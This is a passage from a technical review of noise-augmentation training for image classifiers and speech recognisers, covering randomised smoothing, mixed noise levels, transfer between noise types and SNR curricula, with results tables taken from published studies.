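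Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, because a network can average neighbouring pixels. If a network shrinks a photograph from 224 pixels wide to 32, each new pixel averages a block of 7 × 7 pixels. Averaging 49 independent noise values reduces the noise by a factor of 7, so σ = 0.5 becomes 0.07. By this measure, the 0.5 that worked best on ImageNet is milder than a σ of 0.1 on CIFAR-10. A noise level copied from one data set to another can easily be several times too strong, whether it is a single level or the top of a range.

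### Asking for the same answer at every level

The experiments so far give noisy pictures the same role as clean ones: the network sees the picture and its label. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, make a case for many levels with a different loss. For a clean picture x with label y, they minimise

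L(x, y) + λ · average of D(p(x) ‖ p(x + σε))

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean picture. In the second, p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are identical and grows as they differ. The average is over random noise ε and noise levels σ drawn evenly between 0 and a maximum. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term and was 0.2 or 0.3 in the experiments. Only the first term uses the label. The second penalises the network for changing its probabilities when noise is added, so if the network gives several classes similar probabilities for a clean picture, it can do the same for the noisy versions.

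For small noise, this works much like the curvature penalty that ordinary training with noise adds. Averaged over levels between 0 and σ_max, the divergence comes to about

(σ_max²/6) tr G

where G is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the class probabilities change as the input changes.

The paper then uses this to explain why the method makes predictions stable. Its first bound says that noise δ can change the loss by at most

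‖δ‖ · ‖g‖ + ½ λ_max ‖δ‖²

plus terms that are negligible for small noise. Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the input and λ_max is its largest curvature. Both shrink when training reduces tr G, at least for pictures that the network already classifies confidently and correctly. In experiments on CIFAR-10 the slopes and curvatures were indeed smaller than after ordinary training.

A second bound limits the chance that Gaussian noise changes the probability of the true class by more than a given factor. The bound falls exponentially as the slope and curvature shrink, but it also contains a multiplier of 2ᵈ, where d is the number of values in the picture (3,072 for CIFAR-10). With σ = 0.1 and a change by a factor of e, the part of the bound that depends on the slope drops below 1 only when the slope is below about 0.0014. At larger slopes that part is useless, because a probability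 can't exceed 1 anyway.

This theory supports making the network insensitive to noise, but it gives no reason to vary σ, because a single level at the root-mean-square of the range, σ_max/√3, gives the same small-noise penalty. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis suggest that a network can memorise noise of a fixed strength and then generalise poorly to other noise, which would be a reason to train on several levels.

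In their experiments, training on a range of noise levels worked better than training on a single level. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 in percent, averaged over three runs. "Noisy" is the average over impulse, shot and speckle noise (grain that is stronger in bright areas) at five severities. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and its pictures are the same size as those in CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 noisy | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 noisy |
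|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.3 | 60.3 | 75.8 | 30.6 |
| σ = 0.1 only, with averaging at test time | 90.4 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| σ from 0 to 0.2, ordinary loss | 91.6 | 89.9 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| σ from 0 to 0.2, consistency loss | 93.6 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

Plain mixed-noise training, in the third row, accounts for most of the advantage over the fixed level on noisy pictures. The consistency loss adds 1 to 3 points there. It helps more on clean pictures, where it recovers 2 of the 2.7 points of accuracy lost to mixing on CIFAR-10, 5 of the 8 on CIFAR-100, and 4.7 of the 7.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, whose pictures are 64 pixels wide. This seems the most useful finding in the paper for anyone worried about losing accuracy on clean inputs by mixing noise levels.

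The networks trained on a range of noise levels also had confidence closer to their accuracy. On noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 29.3 points without noise training, 7.5 with the fixed level, and 5.0 with the range. Adding the consistency loss reduced it to 3.9.

The second row is a poor stand-in for single-level training, though, because random self-ensemble also adds noise when it classifies. It makes ten copies of each test picture, adds fresh noise of σ = 0.1 to each copy, and averages the predictions. A clean picture therefore reaches the network with noise of σ = 0.1, while a picture that already has Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 reaches it with √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, which is above the only level the network was trained on. This procedure, rather than the single training level, may account for some of the method's deficit, especially on clean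 pictures. The method was also unstable on Tiny-ImageNet, where its clean accuracy was 34.3%, with a spread of nearly 8 points between runs.

Tuning also probably inflates the margins somewhat. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose their settings to score well on the noise corruptions, and in each run they kept the version of the network with the best clean accuracy on the test set. A better comparison would set the third row against the same network trained at one tuned level, with no noise added at test time, then repeat this with the consistency loss for both.

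### How many of the pictures need noise

Rusak and colleagues added noise to half of their pictures and Ford and colleagues to nearly all, but a much smaller share may be enough. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pictures made noisy. They used Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and three strengths each of salt-and-pepper noise and blur. For each combination they repeated the training ten times, far more than in the other experiments here. They then tested every network on clean pictures and on pictures that all had noise of the strength used in its training.

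Most of the improvement on noisy pictures came by the time 5 to 10% of the training pictures were noisy (5% is 2,250 of 45,000), and larger shares added little. With σ = 0.1, accuracy on clean pictures stayed fairly steady at every share, but with σ = 0.3 and 0.5 it declined as the share grew. A small noisy share therefore gives most of the improvement on noisy pictures and avoids most of the loss on clean ones.

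Each network was trained on a mix of clean pictures and pictures with one strength of noise, so this experiment doesn't test a mix of noise levels. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also didn't test any network at a noise strength other than the one it was trained on. A network trained with 10% of its pictures at σ = 0.5 might do badly at σ = 0.2, for the reasons discussed for the ImageNet network.

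Still, the result suggests that dividing the noisy pictures among several levels matters less than it first appears. Five levels that share the noisy half of a batch get only 10% of the pictures each, but if 5 to 10% is nearly enough for a network to learn one level, the small shares probably aren't the main reason that the set of levels did worse than σ = 0.5 on blur. This is only suggestive, because it applies a result from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. The result also fits the idea that a network can estimate the noise level from the picture itself, in which case the share matters mainly because it determines how many examples of each kind there are to learn from.

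### When the user of the network chooses the noise

In randomised smoothing, the test noise level is known exactly because the person running the classifier adds the noise. The method is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and returns the class predicted most often. A small alteration has little effect on the result because the added noise is much larger.

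Cohen and colleagues proved how large an alteration the vote can withstand. If the most common class wins at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then no alteration shorter than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. The guarantee needs no assumptions about the network, though in practice p is an estimate from a finite number of copies (100,000 in the main experiments) and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, at most 0.1% per picture.

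Cohen and colleagues trained each network with Gaussian noise at the σ they would use for the vote. They reasoned that photographs have so many dimensions that noisy ones lie almost entirely apart from clean ones, so a network trained only on clean photographs has had no training on inputs like those it must classify for the vote. They suspected that a better training method was possible, perhaps one aimed directly at certified accuracy. *Robust and Accurate* (2022), a later paper on smoothing, also treats training for the added noise as necessary for large certified radii. It describes a refinement that adds deliberately misleading examples to the noisy training data, which improves accuracy but takes a lot of computation.

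The guarantee holds however the network was trained, so a mismatch between training noise and voting noise can't invalidate it. But by the formula, if the mismatch reduced the winning share from 90% to 70%, R would fall from 0.64 to 0.26, and if no class won half of the copies, there would be no certificate. Since the user picks σ and can train for it, the usual reason for mixing levels doesn't apply. A network trained on several levels might still be convenient for someone who wants to change σ later without retraining, but at each setting the alternative would be a network trained for exactly that noise.

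Smoothing also makes unknown noise in the input less important. Suppose a camera adds unmeasured noise of σ = 0.1 and smoothing adds noise of σ = 0.5. The two combine to √(0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.51, so the network works at almost the same noise level with or without the camera noise. Smoothing is therefore another way to deal with an uncertain noise level, but it lowers accuracy. On a sample of 500 ImageNet photographs, the smoothed ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues got 67% right with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1, while the ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned on their set of five levels kept 76.1% on clean photographs.

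## Photographs with a different type of noise: where covering every level is not enough

Training a network on every level of one type of noise, from barely visible to overwhelming, may not help it with another type. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained this way beat people on the type of noise they were trained on but did little better than guessing on another. Later experiments, with weaker noise or with networks already trained on ordinary photographs, found a good deal of transfer between types. The reasons for the difference are only partly clear.

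### Nine kinds of picture, twenty networks

Geirhos and colleagues used about a fifth of ImageNet's training photographs, sorted into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on nine kinds of picture: ordinary colour, greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which shifts the wave patterns that make up a picture), rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise.

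Uniform noise adds to each pixel a random number between −w and w, which gives a σ of w/√3. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a share p of the pixels black or white. A network trained on either type saw every level of that type used in the tests, drawn with equal probability. There were eight widths w from 0 to 0.9 and eight shares p from 0 to 95%. Before either type of noise was added, the pictures were made greyscale and reduced to 30% contrast, which puts every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65.

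There were three groups of networks:

- Nine networks trained on one kind of picture each, for 100 passes over the data.
- Nine trained for 200 passes on half uniform noise and half one other kind. (One of them had uniform noise in both halves, which makes it a uniform-noise specialist with twice the training.)
- Two trained for 200 passes on eight of the nine kinds, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise.

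The specialists beat human observers on every distortion that had human scores. At an intermediate strength of blur, for example, the specialist got 92.6% right and people got 49.8%, though people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. The next table shows accuracy in percent on the two noise types, also at intermediate strengths.

| Training pictures | Passes | Uniform noise, w = 0.35 | Salt-and-pepper, p = 20% |
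|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 100 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Uniform noise | 100 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 100 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Uniform noise | 200 | 89.8 | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise and colour photographs | 200 | 84.6 | 6.2 |
| Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise | 200 | 85.4 | 89.6 |
| All kinds except salt-and-pepper | 200 | 71.5 | 13.6 |
| All kinds except uniform noise | 200 | 11.0 | 78.6 |
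| (Human observers) | | 45.6 | not tested |

Training on the full range of uniform noise raised accuracy on uniform noise from 6% to 80% but didn't improve accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise. A mismatch in noise level can't explain this, because the noise is about equally strong in both tests. Uniform noise with w = 0.35 has a σ of 0.20, and turning 20% of the pixels black or white changes these pictures by a root-mean-square of about 0.23. The network had also seen black and white pixels in training, because clipping turned 17% of the pixels pure black or white at w = 0.6 and 44% at w = 0.9.

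Training on a variety of pictures helped only slightly with a new type of noise. The networks trained on eight kinds of picture scored 11% and 13.6% on the noise type left out, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on it. They did well on the types included in their training, although each type made up only about an eighth of their training pictures.

The networks trained on pairs of distortions did better than the first group on the distortions they had trained on, but Geirhos and colleagues caution that this may be largely due to longer training. Going from 100 to 200 passes on uniform noise alone raised accuracy on uniform noise from 80.3% to 89.8%. The eight networks trained for 200 passes on uniform noise and another distortion scored between 82.5% and 85.4%. They did better than the network trained for 100 passes on uniform noise alone, which had seen the same number of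 uniform-noise pictures, but they also had twice as many training steps. Adding a second distortion to uniform noise helped with salt-and-pepper noise only when the second distortion was salt-and-pepper noise itself.

### Two noise types of equal strength can need different rules

A good rule for one type of noise can fail on the other. Suppose a network has to find the brightness of an evenly grey patch of 7 × 7 pixels. With uniform noise of width 0.35, averaging the 49 pixels gives a typical error of 0.03. Taking the midpoint between the darkest and brightest pixels is about three times as accurate, because uniform noise has sharp limits on both sides.

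With 20% salt-and-pepper noise, the patch almost always contains both a black and a white pixel, so the midpoint is 0.5 whatever the true brightness. The best rule for this noise is to ignore the black and white pixels and read the brightness from any other pixel, which gives the exact value. This rule would work poorly on the uniform noise, where a single pixel is typically off by 0.2. Nobody has shown that the ResNet-50s learned rules like these, but training on a single type of noise does nothing to discourage them.

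The types differ even when the noise is weak. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, work out the small-noise approximation for salt-and-pepper noise. A pixel of brightness xᵢ has a chance p of becoming 0 or 1, so its average change is p(½ − xᵢ) and its average squared change is p(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²). Leaving out terms in p²,

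average loss ≈ L(x) + p Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ) ∂L/∂xᵢ + (p/2) Σᵢ (½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²) ∂²L/∂xᵢ²

For Gaussian noise the middle term is zero and every pixel has the same weight in the last one. Wiemann and colleagues interpret the middle term as a penalty on steep slopes. A simpler reading is that moving every pixel a fraction p of the way towards mid-grey would change the loss by the same amount, so weak salt-and-pepper noise acts partly like reduced contrast. No level of Gaussian noise has that effect. (The approximation is rough at the strongest noise in their experiments, where p is 0.65.)

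### Earlier evidence from noise and blur

Earlier work had already shown some of this failure to transfer. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned VGG16, an older image network, on four sets of photographs. Half of each batch was clean and half had Gaussian noise, with σ drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 (0 to 0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1). They trained other networks on blur instead of noise, also over a full range of strengths.

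On 50 ImageNet classes, training on noise raised average accuracy across all noise levels from 52% to 77%, but it raised average accuracy across blur levels only from 28% to 30%. Training on blur raised accuracy on blur to 67% and lowered accuracy on noise to 49%. On the other three sets, training on noise changed accuracy on blur by between −1 and +5 points.

One network trained on both distortions scored 77% on noise and 63% on blur, close to the two specialists' scores. Dodge and Karam did slightly better, with 78% and 68%, by combining three networks, one each for clean, noisy and blurred pictures. A small fourth network estimated how much weight to give each network, based on the picture. This extends the older idea of choosing among specialists from noise levels to types of distortion.

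*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) also found that fine-tuned networks were still much worse than people at recognising ten dog breeds in noise or blur. Those networks had only 25 training photographs per breed, and people could look for as long as they liked. Both differences probably contribute to the opposite result a year later.

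### How much does severity explain?

Rusak and colleagues did find transfer between noise types. Fine-tuning their ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise at one tuned level raised its accuracy on impulse noise, which is closely related to salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. Using the set of five levels raised it to 64%. They respond to the earlier result in a single sentence, saying that Geirhos and colleagues had used "vastly higher noise severities".

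This is right for the tests in the table. On pictures cut to 30% contrast, noise with a σ of 0.20 gives the same SNR as a σ of 0.67 at full contrast. On the full-contrast scale, the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is 0.38, the best single training level was 0.5, and even the mildest salt-and-pepper noise, with p = 10%, is equivalent to about 0.53. But five of the eight levels in the uniform-noise training, counting zero, were no stronger than the noise in ImageNet-C.

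Even mild noise was a problem for networks not trained on noise. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), used uniform noise with w = 0.1, or about 0.19 on the same scale. People's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, and VGG-16's fell from 89.9% to 44.0%.

The strongest evidence that severity is not the whole explanation comes from *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* (Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021). They took a VGG-19 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on clean pictures and pictures with very strong Gaussian noise, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise). They then tested it on salt-and-pepper noise made by the method of Geirhos and colleagues. It did much better than the standard network, so neither strong training noise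 nor this particular test rules out transfer.

The experiments also differ in several other ways. Both experiments that found transfer included clean pictures, but this can't be the decisive factor, because the network trained on half colour photographs and half uniform noise still scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper. Both also started from a pretrained network, which seems to me the most likely explanation, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained from scratch.

 

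The type of training noise may matter too. For Gaussian noise, the best estimate of an even patch is the plain average of its pixels, which also works well for uniform noise and tolerably for salt-and-pepper. Training on Gaussian noise therefore offers no shortcut like the midpoint rule. When Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, the median noise length at the first mistake was almost the same for uniform noise (74.9) as for Gaussian noise. Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 on uniform noise alone, then testing it on salt-and-pepper, would help separate the two explanations.

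Averaging neighbouring pixels works only if their noise is independent. Jang and colleagues also used phase-scrambled noise, which forms cloudy patches much larger than a pixel. Training on Gaussian noise didn't help with phase-scrambled noise, or vice versa, although one network could learn to handle both.

### Newer networks

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn how to combine information across them. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned one on 10,000 ImageNet pictures with either Gaussian noise or blur, at one of three strengths. Training on blur raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Neither kind of training changed accuracy much on the other distortion or on clean pictures.

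The noise here was no stronger than σ = 0.26, so strong noise can't be the reason. But the fine-tuning was brief, and with 1,000 test pictures a gain of two or three points would be hard to detect. Training on Rusak and colleagues' five-level set improved accuracy on blur by only about 3 points, so the two results may not conflict.

Wiemann and colleagues report broader gains from adding noise to every picture in one training pass out of five and none in the other four. Accuracy improved on clean, corrupted and stylistically altered pictures. Salt-and-pepper noise worked better for convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, while Gaussian noise worked better for a vision transformer. The best type of training noise therefore seems to depend on the network as well as on the noise expected in use.

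Transformers can also lose accuracy when the type of noise changes. In *HOLE* (2025), a paper on interpreting neural networks, a vision transformer scored 91.5% on CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 and 62.0% with 10% salt-and-pepper noise. A ResNet-50 scored 63.0% and 10.0%, the second of which is no better than guessing. The salt-and-pepper noise is also stronger, changing the pictures by a root-mean-square of roughly 0.18, so part of the gap comes from the noise level.

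### Varying the type at one strength

If a missing noise type is the problem, one remedy is to vary the type during training. Rusak and colleagues did this with a second network, the generator, which produced noise independently for each pixel. It kept adjusting the noise distribution to make the classifier commit as many mistakes as possible, while the total strength of the noise stayed fixed at about that of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5. Half of the classifier's training pictures were clean, 30% had noise from the current generator and 20% had noise from its earlier versions.

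The researchers then trained new generators against the finished classifier. The median noise length needed to cause a mistake was 95, compared with 32 after Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 and 16 for the original network. After Gaussian training, the classifier could still be fooled by other noise less than half as strong as the Gaussian noise it could withstand.

The classifier averaged 65% on the three noise corruptions in ImageNet-C, the same as the network trained on five Gaussian levels. On the other twelve corruptions, it scored 47.7%, slightly better than training on the best single Gaussian level. Without the earlier versions of the noise in training, the average on the noise corruptions fell to 58%.

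## Speech recognition: fresh noise and the order of noise levels

Classifiers trained on the same noise levels in the same proportions can still turn out very different, depending on whether the noise changes between passes over the data and on the order of the levels. *A Curriculum Learning Method for Improved Noise Robustness in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Braun, Neil and Liu, 2016) tested both factors with a speech recogniser.

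Braun and colleagues trained their network on 7,138 sentences, about 15 hours of speech, that people had read aloud from the Wall Street Journal. The network was recurrent, so it processed each recording in sequence and carried information from one moment to another. It output letters, which a separate language model turned into words. For the noisy training sets, they added pink noise, a hiss whose power falls as the frequency rises, at 11 SNRs from 0 to 50 dB. They tested the network on 333 other sentences, either clean or with noise at SNRs from 50 down to −20 dB. They ran the test once with pink noise and once with babble, which was absent from training.

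The score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words spoken, S the number the recogniser got wrong, D the number it left out and I the number it added. S and D together can't exceed N, but I has no limit, so the rate can pass 100%. A recogniser that outputs nothing scores exactly 100%. The network trained on clean speech scored 152.8% in pink noise at −20 dB, so it added at least 52.8 words for every 100 spoken. A fall from 130% to 95% may therefore mean only that the recogniser adds fewer words, and both transcripts would be useless.

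### The same levels with fixed and fresh noise

For the first mixed set, Braun and colleagues mixed each sentence with a stretch of pink noise at a random SNR and used these same recordings in every training pass. For the second, they remixed each sentence before every pass, using a new stretch of noise and a new SNR. In two more runs, they also added fresh Gaussian noise to the features, the numbers that describe the energy in each frequency band. All of these networks started with the same weights and trained for up to 150 passes. The table gives word error rates in percent.

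| Training | Clean speech | Pink noise, 20 to −10 dB | Babble, 20 to −10 dB | Babble, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech only | 13.8 | 67.9 | 72.1 | 53.0 |
| Mixed once | 17.3 | 51.7 | 68.4 | 53.3 |
| Mixed once, fresh feature noise | 15.7 | 42.1 | 56.9 | 45.4 |
| Remixed every pass | 13.3 | 40.8 | 52.3 | 41.0 |
| Remixed, fresh feature noise | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.0 | 39.5 |

Mixing noise levels raised the error on clean speech by 3.5 points with fixed noise, but not with remixing. The remixed network's error was half a point lower than the clean-trained network's, but that difference is too small to rely on with 333 sentences and one score per method. Both mixed sets cover the same levels in the same proportions, so the increase with fixed noise came from reusing the same noisy recordings, not from mixing levels.

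Remixing also helped a great deal on noisy speech. The averages in the table include levels at which every network fails, but the networks rank in the same order without them. From 20 to 0 dB of pink noise, the clean-trained network has an average error rate of 46.6%, the fixed mix 31.1% and the remixed one 23.8%. At −5 dB, which is noisier than anything in training, their error rates are 109.0%, 90.0% and 73.5%.

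On babble, the fixed mix and clean training average almost the same over the full range, at 53.3% and 53.0%. The fixed mix did better from 20 to 0 dB, where it averages 46.2% against 53.1%, but worse on nearly clean speech and at −5 dB and below, where both networks score well over 100%. The overall comparison also depends on where the range ends. The preprint and the 2017 article by Braun and colleagues give the same scores and describe the full range as ending at −10 dB, but the reported averages match those scores only if it ends at −20 dB. Stopping at −10 dB would put the fixed mix slightly ahead, at 42.5% against 43.2%.

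Braun and colleagues think reusing the recordings hurt because the network came to rely on the particular noise samples. But remixing changed the SNR of each sentence as well as the noise. In the fixed set, only about 45% of the sentences had an SNR of 30 dB or more, so the network never trained on the rest in nearly clean form. With remixing, it trained on every sentence at those levels dozens of times. A shortage of nearly clean sentences may explain some of the worse results on clean speech.

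The run with fresh feature noise helps separate these explanations. It used the fixed recordings, with no additional clean sentences, and cut the penalty from 3.5 points to 1.9. So changing noise seems to account for nearly half the recovery, and the rest needed new noise in the recordings, new SNRs, or both. A cleaner test would keep each sentence at one SNR and redraw only the noise.

Fresh noise doesn't always prevent a drop in performance on clean speech. Bovbjerg, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Robust Personalized Voice Activity Detection in Adverse Conditions*, trained a classifier to decide, for each short slice of sound, whether the target speaker, someone else or nobody is talking. During training they randomly added noise at −5 to 20 dB to half of the recordings, and room echo to half. Mean average precision (maximum 100%) rose from 66.6% to 76.6%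 in noise types from the training set and from 68.0% to 75.4% in café noise, which was not in the training set. On clean speech it fell from 90.6% to 89.2%, averaged over five runs.

The network's small size is a plausible reason. It had about 60,000 parameters, compared with 8.5 million in Braun and colleagues' network, so it had less room to learn separate rules for quiet and noisy inputs. The added echo may also have contributed, since the clean test had none.

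### Starting with the noisiest speech

Remixing lets the noise levels change during training. A schedule that orders examples by difficulty is called a curriculum, and usually runs from easy to hard. Braun and colleagues went from hard to easy, first training their network only at 0 dB, the noisiest level. When its error on a separate set of sentences had not improved for five passes, they added 5 dB to the range, then 10 dB, and so on up to 50 dB. Each stage started from the best network of the previous stage and kept all the earlier levels. They also tried the reverse, starting at 50 dB and adding noisier levels.

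This table compares both schedules with random order on pink noise. All three networks had remixed recordings and fresh feature noise.

| Order of levels | Clean | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 37.6 | 66.3 | 90.2 |
| Noisiest first | 15.9 | 15.9 | 18.5 | 33.7 | 58.8 | 85.9 |
| Cleanest first | 14.6 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 40.2 | 67.8 | 90.9 |

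Starting with the noisiest speech lowered the error at 0 dB and below and raised it everywhere else. On babble, it lowered the error at 10 dB and below, most of all at 0 dB, where the error fell from 64.1% to 57.2%. Averaged over the full range, the error was practically the same as with random order, at 34.4% versus 34.1% on pink noise and 39.6% versus 39.5% on babble.

Braun and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction in error of up to 31.4%, looks more favourable because it compares the schedule with the fixed mix. On babble from 20 to −10 dB, the error falls from 68.4% to 47.0%. Remixing and feature noise alone reduced it to 49.0%, so the order of noise levels contributed only 2 of the 21 percentage points.

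They explain the gain by suggesting that strong noise makes the network explore more possibilities early on, whereas clean speech makes it settle too quickly. A simpler explanation is that the schedule changes how often each noise level appears, because it keeps 0 dB in every stage and adds 50 dB only at the end. Training lasted about 240 passes, of which 50 covered the full range. If the earlier stages were about equally long, roughly a quarter of all training examples had an SNR of 0 dB and only 2% had 50 dB, compared with 9% each in random order. A network trained on that mix would probably do better in noise and worse on clean speech, whatever the order.

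This can't be the full explanation, because the reverse schedule is weighted towards clean examples and still had a higher error on clean speech than random order (14.6% against 13.6%). A fair test of order would use the same examples as the schedule, for the same number of passes, but shuffle them.

### Starting with the cleanest inputs

Most other such schedules start with easy examples, and their results are mixed. Yang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Toward noise-robust whisper keyword spotting on headphones with in-earcup microphone*, trained a small network to recognise 18 whispered commands. Their schedule began with SNRs from 0 to 30 dB and moved the whole range down by 10 dB at a time, ending at −30 to 0 dB. Unlike Braun and colleagues, they dropped the earlier levels as they went.

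With only the outer microphones, the schedule helped at every test level. The F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.788 to 0.828 at 0 dB and from 0.551 to 0.583 at −30 dB. With an added microphone inside the ear cup, the same schedule lowered the score from 0.831 to 0.823 at 0 dB and from 0.676 to 0.645 at −30 dB. Yang and colleagues suspect that the ear cup blocks some noises more than others, so that a schedule based on one SNR doesn't order the two-microphone recordings by difficulty.

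*Noise-Conditioned Mixture-of-Experts Framework for Robust Speaker Verification* (2025) also moves from high to low SNR, training a network with several sub-networks for different noise conditions. It delays extreme noise to keep training stable and help the sub-networks specialise. Outside speech, *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a recipe that moves the lowest SNR back and forth between 10 and −10 dB many times during training. The highest SNR stays at 100 dB so that the network keeps receiving clean examples.

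The clearest evidence on why an easy start might help comes from images. In *Ditch the Denoiser*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a network with DINOv2, a method for learning to describe pictures without labels, when only noisy pictures were available. They trained a denoiser on the noisy pictures, trained the network on the denoised versions, and then restarted its training on the noisy originals. To measure the result, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output.

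On 100 ImageNet classes with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.39, this order raised accuracy on noisy pictures from 55.4% to 68.1% when training lasted 200 passes. The gain fell to 4.3 points with 500 passes and 2.0 with 1,000. On the full ImageNet, at the same σ and with 100 passes, accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 70.9%. The order mainly made learning faster, and most of its advantage disappeared when the network trained for longer or on more pictures. At σ = 1, where many pictures are hard even for people to recognise, the gain on the full ImageNet was still 2.5 points.

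Lu and colleagues also found that part of the gain came from the restart, which resets the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the network. The restart helped even when both stages used noisy pictures. The denoised first stage contributed nearly twice as much, and combining them gained more than the sum of their separate gains. So training in stages can help for reasons unrelated to the order of noise levels. But each of these runs used a single noise level, so they provide little evidence about the best order for a network that must handle many.

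### Wide-range networks and specialists

Braun and colleagues justify trying schedules by claiming that a network trained on a very wide range of SNRs generally does worse at any one of them than a network trained for that SNR. They make this claim just after citing *Noisy training for deep neural networks in speech recognition* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2015), whose results support only part of it.

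Yin and colleagues used about 80 hours of Wall Street Journal speech. Their network trained on clean speech had a word error rate of 4.31% on clean speech, 46.46% with white noise at 10 dB and 77.23% at 5 dB. They then trained networks with white noise at single SNRs from 5 to 30 dB. At each test level, the network trained at that level did best. But the network trained at 5 dB made about ten times as many errors on clean speech as the one trained on clean speech. In later experiments with several noise types at 15 dB, adding some noise-free sentences to the training data largely prevented such losses in accuracy on clean speech and improved some of the scores on noisy speech.

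These results show that specialists do poorly away from their own level. Testing whether a wide-range network loses to them would require comparing it with each specialist at that specialist's level. Yin and colleagues instead trained on white and cafeteria noise, drew each SNR from a bell curve centred on 15 dB, and varied the width of the curve. On those two noise types, errors generally fell as the curve widened, and the best setting was 10. (The symbol suggests a standard deviation of 10 dB, but they call it a variance, which would make the standard deviation 3.2 dB.) Still wider curves could do worse. A moderate mix therefore beat training at 15 dB alone, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader would expect from the citation.

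On noise types absent from training, the best setting was usually 0.1 or less. Yin and colleagues recommend such a small spread for systems that will be used in unknown noise. But a setting of 0.1 typically changes the strength of the noise by less than 4%, so it is effectively the same as training at a single level, and any differences between settings that small are probably due to chance. The result does suggest that a wide range of levels helps less when the noise type is also new.

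Braun and colleagues' table contains a counterexample to their claim. The network trained on clean speech is a specialist in clean speech, but the network trained with remixed noise from 0 to 50 dB did at least as well on it. A specialist with equally varied training data might still have done better, but these experiments didn't include one.

A specialist's advantage also depends on knowing the right noise level, which can be hard to determine. Heymans, Davel and van Heerden (2022), in *Multi-Style Training for South African Call Centre Audio*, imitated call-centre recordings by adding noise to audiobooks and compressing them with a telephone codec. They added the test noise at an SNR of 5 dB. For training, they used noise from a different collection and added it at one of four SNRs. The table shows the error on their development set, averaged over three runs.

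| Training noise | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.1% |
| Different collection, 5 dB | 29.3% |
| Different collection, 10 dB | 27.3% |
| Different collection, 15 dB | 23.3% |
| Different collection, 20 dB | 26.6% |
| Same collection as the test, 5 dB | 19.8% |

The calls had a nominal SNR of 5 dB, but training at that level gave the worst results of the four levels, and worse results than adding no noise. Training at 15 dB worked best. Heymans and colleagues explain that the two collections distribute their energy differently, so their SNRs are not directly comparable.

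At first, none of the combinations they tried beat 15 dB alone. But these combinations added copies of the speech with altered speed or volume, not noise at other SNRs, so the study doesn't show that one tuned level beats a mix of levels. A mix would have to beat 26.6% to improve on the average result of choosing blindly among the four levels, and 23.3% to improve on a level tuned on suitable recordings.

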